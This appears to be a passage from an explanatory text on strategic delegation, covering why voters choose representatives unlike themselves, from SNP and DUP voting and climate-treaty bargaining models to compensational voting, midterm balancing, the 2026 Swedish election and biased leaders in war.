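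In the 2005 election to the British House of Commons, where Northern Ireland's members do not share power with each other, the DUP won nine seats and the Ulster Unionists won one. If voters had wanted the DUP mainly for its strength inside the Assembly, it should have done much worse. Voters may have kept the same party for both bodies, or hoped that its members would bargain with the British government, but the result suggests that its appeal did not depend only on the Assembly's rules.

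### Nationalist votes without support for independence

Some Scottish voters have chosen a party whose main goal they reject. The Scottish National Party (SNP) wants Scotland to leave the United Kingdom. In 2011 it won 45% of the constituency vote and a majority in the Scottish Parliament, although that year's Scottish Social Attitudes survey put support for independence at only 32%. Because only about half the electorate voted, this gap doesn't prove that opponents of independence voted for the SNP. But surveys that ask people both how they voted and whether they support independence have found a minority of SNP voters who oppose it. After the 2014 referendum, in which 55% of voters rejected independence, a poll by Lord Ashcroft found that about one in seven people who had voted SNP had voted No.

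Strategic delegation gives people who want more powers for Scotland, but not independence, a reason to vote for the SNP. The Scottish government negotiates with London over money and powers, and a party that would be happy to leave the UK has less to lose if the talks go badly. London might also concede more to weaken the case for leaving.

She would also be taking less of a risk than it seems, because the SNP had promised to hold a referendum before independence. Its voters could keep it in government and still reject its main policy, as many of them did. But this makes her motive harder to identify, since she might have chosen the SNP because she liked its health policy or its leader. *Constitution or Competence?* (Johns, Mitchell and Carman, 2013) attributes the 2011 result mainly to voters' belief that the SNP was competent in government, an explanation that doesn't depend on bargaining.

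The SNP's results in different elections are suggestive but have the same problem. It won about 20% of the Scottish vote in the British general election of 2010 and more than twice that share in the Scottish election a year later. Voters may have wanted a tougher party in the government that negotiates with London, but the general election was also a contest between Labour and the Conservatives to govern Britain, which the SNP could not win. There was also less money to bargain over than in Besley and Coate's example, because an established formula set most of the yearly changes in Scotland's grant.

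## Delegating climate and public-goods negotiations

When districts share a budget, voters can gain from a representative who wants more spending, because other districts pay part of the bill. In climate negotiations, each country pays for its own emissions cuts, but all countries benefit from them. This gives voters a reason to send a delegate who cares less about the climate than they do. That delegate loses less if the talks fail, so he can hold out until the other side agrees to cut more itself or to pay his country for its share of the cuts.

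### Two countries cutting emissions

Suppose two countries each gain 7 from every unit of emissions that either one cuts, and cutting x units costs a country x²/2. If they act separately, each cuts emissions until another unit would cost it more than 7. Each therefore cuts 7 units, for a net gain of 7 × 14 − 24.5 = 73.5. If they cooperate, they count the benefits to both countries, so each cuts 14 units, for a net gain of 7 × 28 − 98 = 98.

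Suppose each country sends a delegate. The first country's delegate values a unit of abatement at v, and the second's values it at w. If the talks fail, the first delegate sets his country's abatement at v and the second sets his at w. If the talks succeed, the delegates set abatement at v + w in each country, which maximises their joint gain, and one country pays the other so that both delegates gain equally from the agreement.

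If the first country sends someone who values abatement at 4 and the second sends a faithful delegate, the deal requires each country to abate 11. Without a payment, the first delegate would value this deal at 4 × 22 − 60.5 = 27.5 and failure at 4 × 11 − 8 = 36, so he wouldn't sign. The other delegate values the deal at 93.5 and failure at 52.5. To split the gain equally, the second country pays the first 24.75. The first country's voters, who still value abatement at 7, get 118.25 instead of 98. The second country's voters get 68.75, which is less than they would get if both countries had sent faithful delegates and never cooperated.

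In general, the first country receives ¾(w² − v²), so its voters gain

14(v + w) − (v + w)²/2 + ¾(w² − v²).

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives 14 − (v + w) − 3v/2 = 0. The second country faces the same problem, so v and w both equal 4. Each country then abates 8 units, neither pays the other, and each gains 80. Cooperation could have been worth 24.5 to each country, but it is now worth only 6.5. Neither country benefits from going back to a faithful delegate alone, because its gain would fall to 68.75.

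Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, analyzes a similar case without side payments, in which delegates differ in how costly they find abatement. With the numbers above, voters can send someone who acts as if every unit cost 7 more than it does. This reduces their country's negotiated abatement from 14 to 7, the amount they would have chosen on their own, without changing what the other country does. Voters in both countries therefore send such delegates, and the entire gain from cooperation disappears. Harstad notes that this exact cancellation is specific to the model.

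### Who decides if the talks fail

*Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (Segendorff 1998) shows that it matters a great deal who sets national policy if negotiations fail. Under what Segendorff calls strong delegation, the delegates do, as a president would after a failed climate summit. A delegate who cares little about the climate is then both hard to satisfy and a threat, because he would abate very little without an agreement. Under weak delegation, the principals take over again, as a cabinet may when its envoy comes home without a deal. The delegate can still be hard to satisfy, but he can't threaten to abate less if talks fail.

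The two countries in the example used strong delegation. If their voters instead set abatement at 7 after a breakdown, each country would choose a delegate who values abatement at 5.25. Each would then abate 10.5 and gain about 91.9, much closer to the 98 they could get with faithful delegates.

Segendorff's own model has no side payments. Each nation divides one unit of resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that both nations enjoy, such as lower emissions. People's taste for the private good ranges from 0 to 1. The table gives the results when both principals have a taste of 0.2.

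| Arrangement | Delegate's taste for the private good | Share spent on the public good | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | none sent | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate in person | none sent | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Strong delegation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

With strong delegation, both nations do worse than if they had never negotiated. This can't happen with weak delegation, because a principal can always represent herself and get at least what she would get from a breakdown. But nations may not choose weak delegation. In a second essay, Segendorff lets the principals decide how much power their delegates have after a breakdown, and in equilibrium the principals give their delegates full power.

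### When voters may prefer a greener politician

Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, find that when pollution affects every country equally, voters elect politicians who ignore the environment, and the agreement these politicians sign achieves nothing. They also find that if voters know governments can't negotiate, the elected politicians can be greener, the damage lower and the median voter better off than when governments can negotiate.

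Cooperation therefore has two opposite effects, which *Cross-border externalities and cooperation among representative democracies* (2017) compares. It makes politicians consider the benefits to other countries, but it also leads voters to elect politicians who care less about the public good. According to Harstad's summary, cooperation is worthwhile only if demand for the public good is sufficiently convex, roughly meaning that willingness to pay falls steeply at first and then levels off.

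Even without talks, voters may choose politicians less green than themselves if each unit of abatement is worth less than the one before. They have no reason to do so in the first example, where every unit is worth 7. Suppose instead that total abatement of A is worth 12A − A²/2 to each country. With faithful ministers, each country abates 4 and gains 56. If one country appoints a minister who gives the environment half as much weight as its voters do, it abates only 2.4. The other country responds by abating 4.8, and the first gains 57.6. If both countries choose ministers this way, each minister gives the environment about 62% of the voters' weight, and each country gains only 52.1. Siqueira (2003), in *International externalities, strategic interaction, and domestic politics*, finds a similar loss when countries set their own taxes on polluting goods, if each country's pollution harms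 the other.

Pollution taxes can have the opposite effect if they drive factories abroad. A country may keep its tax low for fear of losing factories to its neighbour. If the neighbour appoints a minister known to favour high taxes, the country has less to fear and can raise its own. Roelfsema (2004), in *Strategic Delegation of Environmental Policy Making*, finds that voters who care enough about the environment therefore prefer a politician greener than themselves. If countries negotiate their policies together, these voters prefer a politician less green than themselves, to free-ride. The case for a greener politician also fails when pollution does the same harm wherever it comes from, as greenhouse gases do, so it applies better to river pollution than to the climate.

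Countries may also choose representatives who differ from their voters in opposite directions. In a model by Altamirano Cabrera (2008), two unequal countries negotiate without side payments. One elects a government greener than its median voter, and the other elects a less green one. Their agreement still produces more abatement than no cooperation would.

### Permit markets and treaty design

Governments sometimes limit emissions by issuing permits that firms can trade. If two countries link their permit markets, firms can make cuts wherever they are cheapest. Each government still decides how many permits to issue, but its firms can now sell spare ones abroad. Habla and Winkler (2016), in *Strategic Delegation and International Permit Markets*, find that linking therefore makes it more attractive to appoint a delegate who cares less about the environment and will issue more permits. As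 a result, linking can leave a country worse off even when it would have benefited if delegates shared their countries' preferences. They suggest this is one reason links are rare. The existing links they cite are the European Union's market, which Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein joined, and the one between California and Québec. Simpler explanations for the rarity include disagreement over how far to cut emissions and objections to sending money abroad.

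A treaty could reduce the incentive to send reluctant delegates by leaving delegates less to bargain over. Harstad considers a joint project that every country must accept or reject as a whole. Without side payments, voters do best with a delegate who shares their preferences, because he can only say yes or no. With side payments, a reluctant delegate gets more compensation. Suppose the project is worth 6 to each country plus a common shock, which is equally likely to take any value from −10 to 10 and becomes known after the countries have chosen their delegates. Delegates who share their voters' preferences would accept the project 80% of the time. If side payments are possible, two countries would each send someone who values the project at −2 before the shock, and it would go ahead only 40% of the time. Ten countries would each send someone who values it at −8.4, and it would go ahead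 only 8% of the time.

Side payments are still useful when countries differ a lot, since they can win over a country that would otherwise lose from the project. Harstad also points out that letting countries make different emissions cuts works much like letting them pay each other. Requiring equal cuts could therefore produce more faithful delegates, but it would be wasteful if some countries can cut much more cheaply than others.

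The timing of delegation also matters. In the simplest models, no more than three countries join a climate treaty voluntarily, although a less ambitious treaty may attract more. Spycher and Winkler find that strategic delegation cancels this gain in membership if countries choose their delegates after deciding whether to join. If countries choose delegates first and let the delegates decide whether to join, the principals can achieve the best possible outcome.

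Delegates must also keep their promises once a treaty is signed. A minister who finds abatement costly has more reason to cheat, and if other countries expect this, they may cut their own emissions less. Harstad argues that voters may do better with a greener minister, whose promises other countries will believe.

### Experiments with elected delegates

In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011) studied delegates who had nobody to bargain with. They put 216 people, mostly students, into groups of nine and gave each person 100 tokens per round. Each token contributed to a common account paid every member of the group 0.15 tokens. Individuals therefore lost money by contributing, but if everyone contributed everything, each member ended up with 135 tokens.

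When members chose their own contributions and could not talk, contributions fell to about 1%. Other groups elected one member each round to set everyone's contribution, and their average stayed above 85%. The elected member could have earned 220 by keeping her own tokens and making everyone else contribute. But groups tended to elect people who had been generous in earlier rounds, and those who made everyone contribute fully won the next election 93% of the time, compared with 30% for those who exempted only themselves. Elections did not always protect the minority. In one group, five members agreed to make the other four pay.

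These voters mostly chose cooperative delegates, as expected when a delegate decides for everyone who shares the benefits. *Providing global public goods* (Kocher, Tan and Yu, 2014) added rival groups. Three groups of three shared one public good, and each group elected a delegate who set its members' contributions for three rounds. Each point a group contributed returned half a point to that group and one point in total to the other two, so every group could gain by free-riding.

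Players contributed an average of 48% of what they had when delegates decided for them, compared with 10% when they decided individually. The delegates rarely exploited their own voters, and 85% of the time they set equal contributions for all three group members, including themselves. But contributions fell from about 60% to 35% over 18 rounds. Delegates whose groups had contributed more than average cut back sharply in the next round, while those whose groups had contributed less raised their contributions by a smaller amount. Voters were also less likely to re-elect a delegate who had contributed more than the other groups' delegates. They seem to have wanted a delegate who was fair to them and didn't let other groups take advantage, rather than a free-rider.

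*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment closest to a climate summit. Six "countries" of three students each started with €120 per country and together had to contribute €360 over ten rounds, so the fair share was €60 per country. If they fell short, everyone had a 90% chance of losing their remaining money. A computer picked the representatives at random for the first game, and the students elected them before the second and third.

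Representatives re-elected after the first game had contributed significantly less than those voted out. After the second game this difference was no longer significant, but candidates who had pledged to contribute less than their share did better than the others. When representatives gave less than their share, others often made up the difference. Suppose one country gives only €48 and three give €60. If the other two each give €66, the group reaches the target and those two keep €54 each. If one of them gives only €60, the group falls short and that country can expect to keep just €6. Milinski and colleagues call this extortion, because a country that refuses to pay its share leaves the others better off paying for it. Fair representatives made up the whole shortfall in 4 of the 15 groups in the first game and in 10 by the third.

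This fits the theory's claim that a less cooperative delegate can make others pay more, but it is weaker evidence that voters choose such delegates strategically. Players whose own pledges were selfish cast 71% of their votes for selfish candidates. Players whose pledges were fair cast 79% of their votes for fair candidates and only 15% for selfish ones, whereas strategic delegation would lead many of them to back a selfish candidate. Players could also vote for themselves, which may explain much of the match between pledges and votes.

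Delegation can also change behaviour when representatives are not elected. In the first game, randomly chosen representatives contributed significantly less, relative to the target, than people in groups of six who played for themselves. *Delegation and Public Pressure in a Threshold Public Goods Game* (İriş, Lee and Tavoni, 2015) also found slightly lower contributions when four teams elected delegates to a similar game. To find out how much of such a drop comes from voters' choices, researchers need to compare elected delegates with randomly chosen ones in the same game. *Delegation and Endowment Heterogeneity in a Threshold Public Goods Game*, a registered experiment, is designed to make this comparison.

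### Evidence from real governments

None of these studies tests the prediction directly in the field. The experiments also leave out the signed agreements and side payments that the main example depends on. Kocher and colleagues say delegation over global public goods is difficult to study outside the laboratory because there is little controlled data.

Habla and Winkler mention one real appointment. In 2014 Miguel Arias Cañete, a centre-right politician whose family had been involved in the oil industry, became the EU's climate commissioner. They see this as a strong signal to other governments. But commissioners' jobs also depend on bargaining between countries and parties within the EU, so the appointment is weak evidence that anyone was trying to get a better climate deal.

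A direct test would check whether voters or governments choose less green people once a post gains the power to negotiate. The voters' views would have to stay much the same, and climate policy would have to matter enough to affect their choice. In a national election, a voter may pick a less green candidate for his tax plans, without considering the next climate summit.

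## Voting for an extreme party to offset compromise

A climate delegate who cares little about emissions helps his country only because other countries respond, by cutting more or by paying. But voters can have a reason to choose someone unlike themselves even if nobody responds, as long as they expect policy to be a compromise between the parties' positions.

Suppose parties stand on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and a voter is at 6. Whichever party she supports will govern with partners at 4, and policy will be the average of the two positions. She gets the policy she wants by supporting a party at 8, because a party at 6 would bring policy only to 5. Kedar (2005), in *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties*, calls this compensational voting, which means voting for a party beyond one's own position because compromise will pull the outcome back.

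Voting for an extreme party to offset compromise differs from commitment. Schelling's house buyer gained because the seller lowered her price when she saw that he could not pay more. In the coalition, the partners at 4 behave the same way whichever party joins them. The party at 8 doesn't have to threaten to leave, and nobody needs to know why people voted for it.

But the argument requires policy to be something like an average. In the earlier spending bill example, the opponent offered each delegate the least they would accept, so an extremist who feared a shutdown got less than a stubborn moderate. If coalition talks work like that, an extreme party that gives way easily doesn't help the voter.

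The best party for her also depends on how much weight it will have. If its share of the weight is s and its partners are at q, policy matches her own position v when the party is at

p = (v − (1 − s)q)/s.

The best party for the voter is at 8 if it has half the weight, at 9 if it has 40%, and at 12, which is off the scale, if it has a quarter. A voter who expects her party to be a junior partner may therefore want it to be as extreme as possible. But if the party has half the weight, 10 is too extreme, because it produces a policy of 7, which is no better for her than the 5 she would get from a party at 6.

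### Two ways to judge a party

Kedar assumes that voters judge a party partly by how close it is to them and partly by what it does to policy. To judge its effect on policy, they compare the expected outcome with what it would be if the party did not exist. Kedar's example is a German who watches the evening news and wonders what politics would look like without the Greens. If P is the policy with the party and P₀ the policy without it, the party's value to a voter at v is

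−β(v − p)² + (1 − β)[(v − P₀)² − (v − P)²].

The weight β runs from 0, for a voter who cares only about outcomes, to 1, for one who chooses the nearest party. In the example, policy would be at 4 without the voter's party. A party at 8 scores 4 for its effect on policy and −4 for its distance from her, while a party at 6 scores 3 for effect and 0 for distance. She therefore prefers the party at 8 only if β is below 0.2.

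For most values of β she wants something in between. If β is 0.5, her ideal party is at 6.4. So the voter in this model doesn't always prefer the more extreme party. She needs some idea of how strong the parties will be, but she doesn't have to coordinate with anyone or predict each neighbour's vote.

### The test in four parliamentary democracies

If voters care about outcomes, they should compensate more where parties share power. Kedar compared the Netherlands and Norway, where coalitions or minority governments are normal, with Britain and Canada, where one party usually governs alone. The data came from post-election surveys in Britain (1987), Norway (1989), Canada (1997) and the Netherlands (1998), with 429 to 1,716 voters in each main analysis. People placed themselves and the parties on a left–right scale, or on seven separate issues in Britain. Kedar then estimated the β that best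 explained their votes, allowing for differences such as age, education and union membership.

This required a measure of each party's influence on policy. Kedar used three: the party's share of seats, its share of votes, and a mixture of its shares of seats and ministries, with seats given three times as much weight. The table shows the estimates of β. A lower β means more compensation.

| Measure of influence | Netherlands | Norway | Britain | Canada |
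|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Votes | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Seats and ministries | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Dutch voters compensated more than British or Canadian voters on every measure. The result for Norway is less clear. Its estimates are mostly lower than those for Britain and Canada, but the margins of error often overlap, and on the votes measure Canadians seem to have compensated slightly more than Norwegians.

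These estimates imply only a modest taste for extreme parties. The voter at 6 in the example would want her party at about 6.35 with the Dutch figure of 0.54, and at about 6.1 with the British figure of 0.83. Even so, with the Dutch figure she would rather have her party at 7.5 than at 5, although 5 is closer to her, while with the British figure she would rather have it at 5.

The pattern held when Kedar changed how the model measured distance, or used people's ratings of the parties instead of their votes. It disappeared when she replaced each voter's view of where the parties stood with the average view. Kedar reasonably argues that voters can act only on their own views. But people tend to think a party they like agrees with them, which makes them look more like proximity voters than they are. If the British did this more than the Dutch, the estimates would differ for reasons unrelated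 to power-sharing. Kedar cites research that found no systematic difference of this kind between the United States, France and Norway, but it did not cover Britain or the Netherlands.

Four countries are also too few to show which feature of a political system matters. *How Diffusion of Power in Parliaments Affects Voter Choice* (Kedar, 2005) extended the analysis to 14 parliamentary democracies and again found more compensatory voting where institutions led to more compromise in policymaking.

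### Is it just a taste for strong positions?

Political scientists had been arguing for years about two simpler theories. According to proximity theory, people vote for the party nearest to them. According to directional theory, they prefer a party that takes a strong stand on their side of the issue. In the simplest version of directional theory, a party's score is the voter's distance from a neutral point multiplied by the party's distance from it. If the neutral point is 5, a voter at 6 gives a party at 8 a score of 1 × 3 = 3 and a party at 6 a score of 1 × 1 = 1. She prefers the party at 8, as a compensating voter would, but she would prefer it even if it could govern alone. Directional theorists add that voters reject parties more extreme than some limit.

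Kedar's tests reject pure proximity voting for all four countries and all three measures, but directional theorists reject it too, so a β below 1 doesn't show which theory is right. The difference between countries is stronger evidence that voters are offsetting compromise, because a voter who just likes strong positions has no reason to care whether parties share power.

The theories also predict different votes when the other parties change. If the partners in the example were at 9 instead of 4, the voter at 6 would get her ideal policy from a party at 3. A compensating voter might therefore switch to a party on the left, while a directional voter would still choose one on the right. A voter at exactly 5 is indifferent between all parties in the directional theory, but she can have a clear preference if she wants to offset someone else's influence.

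Compensating also takes more thought. In earlier work on the Netherlands, Kedar found that it was more common among people with more education and weaker ties to a party. Directional theorists had predicted that politically sophisticated people would be less likely to vote directionally, but when they tested this, directional voting dominated at every level of sophistication. The Dutch result fits compensation better, though education may affect votes in other ways, and the result comes from only one country.

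### Using one office to check another

Voters can also compensate for a president by voting for the other party in legislative elections. Political scientists call this balancing, and Alberto Alesina and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known theory of it. In their account, American policy is a compromise between the president and Congress, so voters whose views fall between the two parties' may prefer divided government, in which one party holds the presidency and the other controls Congress.

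Suppose the parties are at 2 and 8, and the president and Congress have equal weight. If a president from the party at 8 faces an evenly split Congress, whose average position is 5, policy is at 6.5. A voter at 6 finds this slightly too far to the right, so at the midterm election she votes for the party at 2, although the party at 8 is closer to her. Two years earlier, when either party could have won the presidency, she expected policy to be at 3.5 or 6.5. The average was 5, which is to her left, so she voted for the party at 8. She switches at the midterm because she now knows who is president, although her views haven't changed.

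Balancing would explain why the president's party usually loses House seats at midterms. It lost them again in November 2026, when Democrats won at least 258 seats, the largest House majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Democrats also took the Senate. But Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, credits President Trump's erratic leadership and strong Democratic candidates, neither of which involves balancing. Bos and Judd showed that parties' choices of candidates could also produce midterm losses, even if every voter chose the nearest candidate.

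One prediction more specific to balancing is that the president's party should lose more in the midterms after a surprising presidential result. When moderates are sure who will become president, they can balance in the presidential year and have no reason to switch two years later. A 1999 study by Kenneth Scheve and Michael Tomz found more balancing after surprises.

*Voice and Balancing in US Congressional Elections* (2021) used surveys of more than 230,000 people from 1956 to 2018 to look for voters who balance against the president's party. About 6% were "torn" voters, who placed themselves exactly midway between the two parties. Between presidential and midterm elections, support for the president's party fell by 3.7 points overall. It fell by 5.4 points among torn voters, but that drop was not statistically significant. Among torn voters who identified with the president's party, support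 fell by a statistically significant 9.7 points.

The study's explanation is that these partisans switch both to moderate policy now and to warn their own president to move towards the centre before the next election. The switching is rather weak evidence for balancing on its own, since people who were only torn showed no clear effect. A Republican midway between the parties may also be loosely attached to her own, and could drift away for other reasons.

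### Presidents elsewhere and German state elections

*Balancing Strong (and Weak) Presidents* (Kedar 2009) applies the same reasoning to other presidential systems, where voters may support politicians unlike themselves because they expect the president and the legislature to compromise. Presidents' parties in other countries also tend to lose ground in legislative elections held separately from the presidential one. Kedar reports in *Voting for Policy, Not Parties*, the book that contains this analysis, that the tests take account of electoral rules, timing and differences in turnout. Because the losses also occur in other countries, they are less likely to come from something peculiar to the United States, but a president who disappoints voters can lose support in any country.

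In a federation, voters can use state elections to check the national government. This is especially useful in Germany, where state governments sit in the upper house of parliament, the Bundesrat, and can block many federal laws. *Compensatory Vote in Federations* (Kedar 2009) compares the Social Democrats' and Greens' combined results in state elections with their results in the same states in the federal election of September 1998, which they won. They did only 1.2 points worse in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, which elected its state assembly on the same day, and 3.2 points worse in Hesse four and a half months later. They did 13.6 points worse on average in the four states that voted in September 1999, and 19.4 points worse in Saxony-Anhalt in April 2002.

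These losses made the coalition look doomed, but it won the next federal election in September 2002. Some voters may have wanted the coalition to govern Germany but not to control the states as well, or they may have used state elections to complain and then come back when national power was at stake. The small gap on the day of the federal election fits both explanations, because voters did not yet have a new government to balance or complain about. The states also differ, so the larger loss in Saxony-Anhalt doesn't show that balancing grew over time.

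### When voters misjudge the coalition

A voter can offset compromise only if she has some idea of who will govern. Kedar argues that this takes very little information. Britons see one party govern after almost every election and Norwegians see parties bargain, so both can tell roughly how much compromise to expect. It is harder to predict which parties will form a coalition, and a voter who guesses wrong can end up with policies she likes less.

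Suppose the partners at 4 will govern with the party at 6, but may refuse to govern with the party at 8 and rule alone instead. A vote for the party at 8 leads to a policy of 6 if that party joins the government and 4 if it doesn't. If the voter's loss is her distance from the policy, she should vote for the party at 8 when its chance of joining is above one half. If her loss is the square of that distance, so large misses matter more to her, the chance must be above three quarters.

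Bahnsen, Stoetzer and Gschwend (2025) found in *Coalition-Directed Voting under Uncertainty* that people were less likely to vote for a party with unclear coalition prospects, even when the government they could expect from it was equally good on average. A survey experiment that varied how clear a party's prospects were gave the same result. Extreme parties often have the least certain prospects, so this apparent dislike of uncertainty should discourage some voters from supporting them to offset compromise.

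People in the same country may also expect quite different amounts of compromise, but earlier tests assumed they all expected the same. In *Compensational Voting and Perceptions of Power Sharing and Compromise among Voters*, Angelova, Müller and Bäck designed a survey in 12 European countries to measure these expectations directly. Respondents say what share of the vote they expect each party to get, which parties they expect to govern and where they expect the government to stand. Researchers can then test whether people consider only the parties' strength in parliament, as in Kedar's simplest measure, or also who will be in government. If people who expected more compromise chose more extreme parties than others with the same views, that would be strong evidence for compensation.

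### If everyone overshoots

Voting for an extreme party to offset compromise can also backfire if too many people do it. In the example, the party at 8 produces a policy of 6 only because it has half the weight. If so many people at 6 vote for it that it gets 80%, policy moves to 7.2. They would have done better voting for a party at 6, which with the same share would have produced a policy of 5.6.

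Voters can avoid this if they follow the polls. A voter who sees that the party at 8 is already strong has less reason to vote for it, and may go back to a moderate party. In *How Polling Trends Influence Compensational Coalition-Voting*, Fredén studied eight Swedish elections and argues that a significant share of voters adjust their votes this way, based on how strong the parties are within the coalition they prefer.

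The American midterm surveys provide more direct evidence. Torn partisans of the president's party turned against it most when it was expected to do well. For each extra point the party had in the final Gallup poll, relative to its result two years earlier, its support among them fell by about another 1.7 points. In 2006 and 2010, when the party was heading for a heavy defeat, they became more likely to vote for it. Simple discontent with the president does not easily explain this, because it should have been strongest in those years. However, the estimate comes from only 16 midterms, and these voters are a small part of the electorate.

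### Radical-right parties as partners in government

For a long time, mainstream parties in many European countries refused to govern with the radical right, so a voter could support a radical-right party to pull policy to the right with little risk of putting it in the cabinet. Fredén and Bol argue in *Compensational strategic voting in times of viable populist radical right parties* that this changes once mainstream parties are willing to work with it. They predict that some voters will vote for a party to the left of their favourite, to offset the influence they expect the radical right to have in a right-wing coalition. Others will return to their first choice, because a radical-right party with a chance of governing is no longer just a protest party.

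Fredén and Bol test this in Sweden, where the centre-right parties stopped shunning the radical-right Sweden Democrats in 2019 and a survey questioned the same voters before and after. This is a better test than comparing countries because it shows whether people changed their vote when a party's prospects changed. However, the centre-right parties may have changed their approach because their own voters were already warming to the Sweden Democrats.

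The Swedish election of September 2026 looks like an example of the leftward move. The centre-right prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had said he would give the Sweden Democrats ministries if he won. With 94% of districts counted, the Sweden Democrats had fallen three points to 17.6%, their first loss since entering parliament in 2010, according to IEP Berlin's *Wahlmonitor* (2026). The small Liberal party did better than most forecasts, and about 42% of its voters had voted for Kristersson's Moderates four years earlier. Some of them may have wanted a stronger liberal voice in a government that included the radical right.

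But they may only have wanted to keep the Liberals above the 4% of the vote that a party needs to enter parliament, so that the right would not lose those seats. Swedes have done this before. *Strategisk röstning i riksdagsvalet* (2019) reports that 15% of voters in 2018 chose a party other than the one they said they preferred, and that the Christian Democrats, who were polling at the threshold, gained from such votes. Election results don't show whether people voted to keep an ally in parliament or to shift the coalition's policy.

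The government that emerged would also have been very hard to predict. *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power* (Cole, 2026) describes how the left-wing bloc won 176 seats to the right's 173, but the Centre Party then left the bloc to join Kristersson. The new four-party government has no Sweden Democrat ministers, but with only 136 seats it will often need the Sweden Democrats' votes to pass its budget and reforms. The Centre Party's leader had ruled out working with a government that depended on them. Anyone who voted for the Centre Party to reduce the Sweden Democrats' influence helped to create a government that depends on their votes.

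## Leaders more willing to fight than their country

Voters who choose an extreme party to offset compromise expect policy to end up between the parties' positions. A leader who would gladly fight can help his country without this averaging, because an opponent that would rather avoid war may give up money or territory to keep the peace. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) explains why citizens may therefore want a leader who gains more from war than they do, and how this can lead to a war that is bad for both countries.

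"Political Bias and War" measures a leader's willingness to fight by his political bias, which is his share of the country's gains from war divided by his share of its losses. Suppose a dictator owns 10% of his country's wealth, and so bears 10% of its losses, but would keep 20% of anything it won. His bias is 20/10 = 2, while an unbiased leader has a bias of 1. The gains need not be money. A general may become more powerful after a victory, and a president may find it easier to win re-election in wartime. A leader who expects to lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

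### What a biased leader demands

Suppose two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. The winner takes 50 from the loser, and fighting costs each side 10. For a country as a whole, the possible gain and loss cancel out, so war costs it 10 on average.

The dictator, by contrast, expects to gain 1.5 from a war. He has an even chance of gaining 20% of 50, which is worth 5 on average, and an even chance of losing 10% of 50, which costs him 2.5 on average. His 10% share of the cost of fighting is 1. If he also keeps 20% of any payment from the other country, it must pay at least 7.5 to stop him attacking. An unbiased leader of that country would pay up to 10 to avoid war, so he pays and there is peace.

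If the dictator would keep 30% of any gains, his bias is 3. He expects to gain 4 from a war, so he demands 13.3 to stay at peace. The other country expects to lose only 10 by fighting, so it refuses and there is war. This happens even though the war destroys 20 and both sides know the odds and are free to make a deal. In general, a leader with bias B demands 25 − 35/B, which reaches 10 when B is about 2.33. With any higher bias, no payment acceptable to both sides can prevent the war. If both leaders have a bias of 2, both want to fight, and neither will pay.

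These figures depend on the leader valuing a payment as much as the same gain from a war. If he kept only 10% of a payment, perhaps because a payment brings no glory, the dictator with a bias of 2 would demand 15 and there would be war. The highest bias that allows peace in this example would fall to 1.8. Jackson and Morelli's general results don't depend on the leader valuing the two equally.

Bias also affects which wars a leader will start. With no payments, an unbiased leader in the example attacks only if his chance of winning is above 60%, while a leader with a bias of 2 attacks if it is above 40%. This could explain why weak countries sometimes start wars they expect to lose.

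### Peace between unbiased countries

Jackson and Morelli prove that two countries with unbiased leaders never go to war if they can pay each other and the recipient can commit to peace. At most one of them wants a war, and because war destroys wealth, there is always a payment that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose a country with a wealth of 10 faces one with 100, and each is equally likely to win a war. War costs each side a tenth of its wealth, and the loser also gives the winner half of its prewar wealth. The poor country has little to lose and expects to gain 21.5, while the rich one expects to lose 32.5. If the rich country instead pays the poor one any amount between those figures, both are better off than they would expect to be after a war.

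The promise of peace is essential, though, because after receiving 21.5, the poor country has 31.5 to the rich one's 78.5 and would still gain by attacking. It would take a payment of 35.8 to give the poor country too much to lose, and the rich country would rather fight than pay that much. A larger payment can even be more dangerous than a smaller one. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 8 keeps the peace, but a payment of 10 shifts the balance of power so much that the country receiving it attacks. If each country's chance of winning equals its share of their combined wealth, an unbiased country never wants a war.

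Jackson and Morelli offer this as a new explanation for why democracies rarely fight each other. It holds only if democratic leaders are less biased than dictators, which seems likely, but they assume it rather than measure it. Two democracies could still go to war if their leaders were biased enough.

### Why a country might choose a biased leader

If countries can't pay each other, citizens do best with an unbiased leader, who makes the decision about war that they would make themselves. If countries can pay each other, citizens may do better with a leader who counts every gain double. The table shows what each country can expect in the first example, counting gains and losses as an ordinary citizen would.

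| Bias of the two leaders | Outcome | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Peace without payment | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | Second country pays | +7.5 | −7.5 |
| 2 and 2 | War | −10 | −10 |
| 3 and 1 | War | −10 | −10 |

If the second country has an unbiased leader, the first does better with a leader whose bias is 2. Once the first country has such a leader, the second is better off keeping its unbiased one, since paying 7.5 is better than losing 10. Economists call this a hawk–dove game, because each country wants a hawkish leader only if the other has a dovish one. The second country must also be able to recognise that the first's leader is a hawk, since it won't pay to avoid a war it doesn't expect.

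If countries can choose any level of bias, there is always an equilibrium without war, and in every such equilibrium at least one leader has a bias above 1. A country that chooses first would pick a leader with a bias of 7/3 and receive 10. The other country can protect itself if it chooses a mildly hawkish leader in time. For example, a leader with a bias of 1.2 would pay at most 5 to avoid war, so the first country would do best with a leader with a bias of 1.75, who would demand exactly 5. If both leaders have a bias of 1.4, neither country pays.

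War can also occur in equilibrium, with each country picking an extreme hawk because it expects the other to do the same. Jackson and Morelli consider such equilibria less plausible, because they require a country to expect its rival to pick an extreme hawk when the rival has little reason to.

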